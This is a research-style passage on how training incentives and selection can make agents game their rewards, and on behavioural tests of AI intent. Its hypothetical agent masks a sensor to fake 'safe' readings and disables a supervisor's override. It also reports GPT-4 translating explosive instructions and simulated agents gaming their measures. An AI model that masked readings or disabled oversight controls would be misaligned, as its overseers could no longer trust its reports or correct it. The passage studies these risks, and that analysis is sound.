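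The supervisor who set each shift's bonus by the share of earlier "safe" readings created an incentive of this kind. A learner that gets credit only for the current shift does nothing. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of this agent, and leftover randomness makes them mask the sensor on 0% to 18% of shifts. A copy that masks on a share x of its shifts earns a long-run average of 0.9x, so the copy that masks most earns 0.162 and the copy that never masks earns nothing. If the developer keeps the copies with the best averages, masking becomes more common, although no copy learned within a shift that masking increases its reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, repeatedly copying the best versions had the same kind of effect on users' preferences.

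The training record can also matter. Suppose the leak agent earns the original reward for the sensor's reading, and a supervisor blocks half of its attempts to mask the sensor, making it do nothing instead.

| Plan | Value if training credits the action carried out | Value if training credits the action attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mask | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Disable the supervisor's override, then mask, for a further 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

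If training credits the action the agent carried out, the supervisor's interventions don't affect the estimate for masking. The agent keeps trying to mask and has no reason to touch the override. If training credits the action the agent attempted, the interventions make masking look worse than repairing. The agent then disables the override if it can reach it and otherwise repairs the pipe. The two agents act in the same world and receive the same rewards, so a diagram of that world can't show which one a developer has trained.

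### Measuring intent

Another approach is to test the finished system, using a behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' definition of intent. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the system intended the outcome. For example, if an observer guaranteed a "safe" reading, an agent that had been masking the sensor to get one would stop. The observer doesn't need to know the system's goal. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the system always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strictly higher utility.

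Researchers applied the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. By default, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not, at least on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was moved, so it had intended to get the coin.

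Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

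One of the tests gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But it may have failed to recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming the explosive may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can therefore also change the model's understanding of the situation or its goal.

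These are single demonstrations, with no figures for how often the test gives the right answer. A thorough test would also have to guarantee combinations of outcomes, because some outcomes may matter only together. Twenty possible outcomes give more than a million combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible.

An auditor might also look for intent in a model's written reasoning, but this is useful only if the reasoning influences the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this with 396 pairs, each combining the prompt for one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. In 201 cases, the inserted alternative differed from the action the model eventually chose. How often the model's preferred action switched to the inserted action depended on how strongly the model already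 favoured its eventual choice.

| Probability the model already gave to its eventual action | Switched to the inserted action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

Reasoning text therefore influences what the model does, but less so once the model has almost settled on an action. An auditor who read only the last part of the reasoning could miss the text that had more influence on the choice.

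Language models may also fail to respond to an incentive at all. In Su's experiment on 60 tasks with checkable results, encouraging words had no detectable effect. Su also ran a simulation in which a package of incentives cut the rate at which agents gamed their measures from 0.333 to 0.115. Su had programmed those agents to respond to incentives, so the simulation can't show that a trained language model would.
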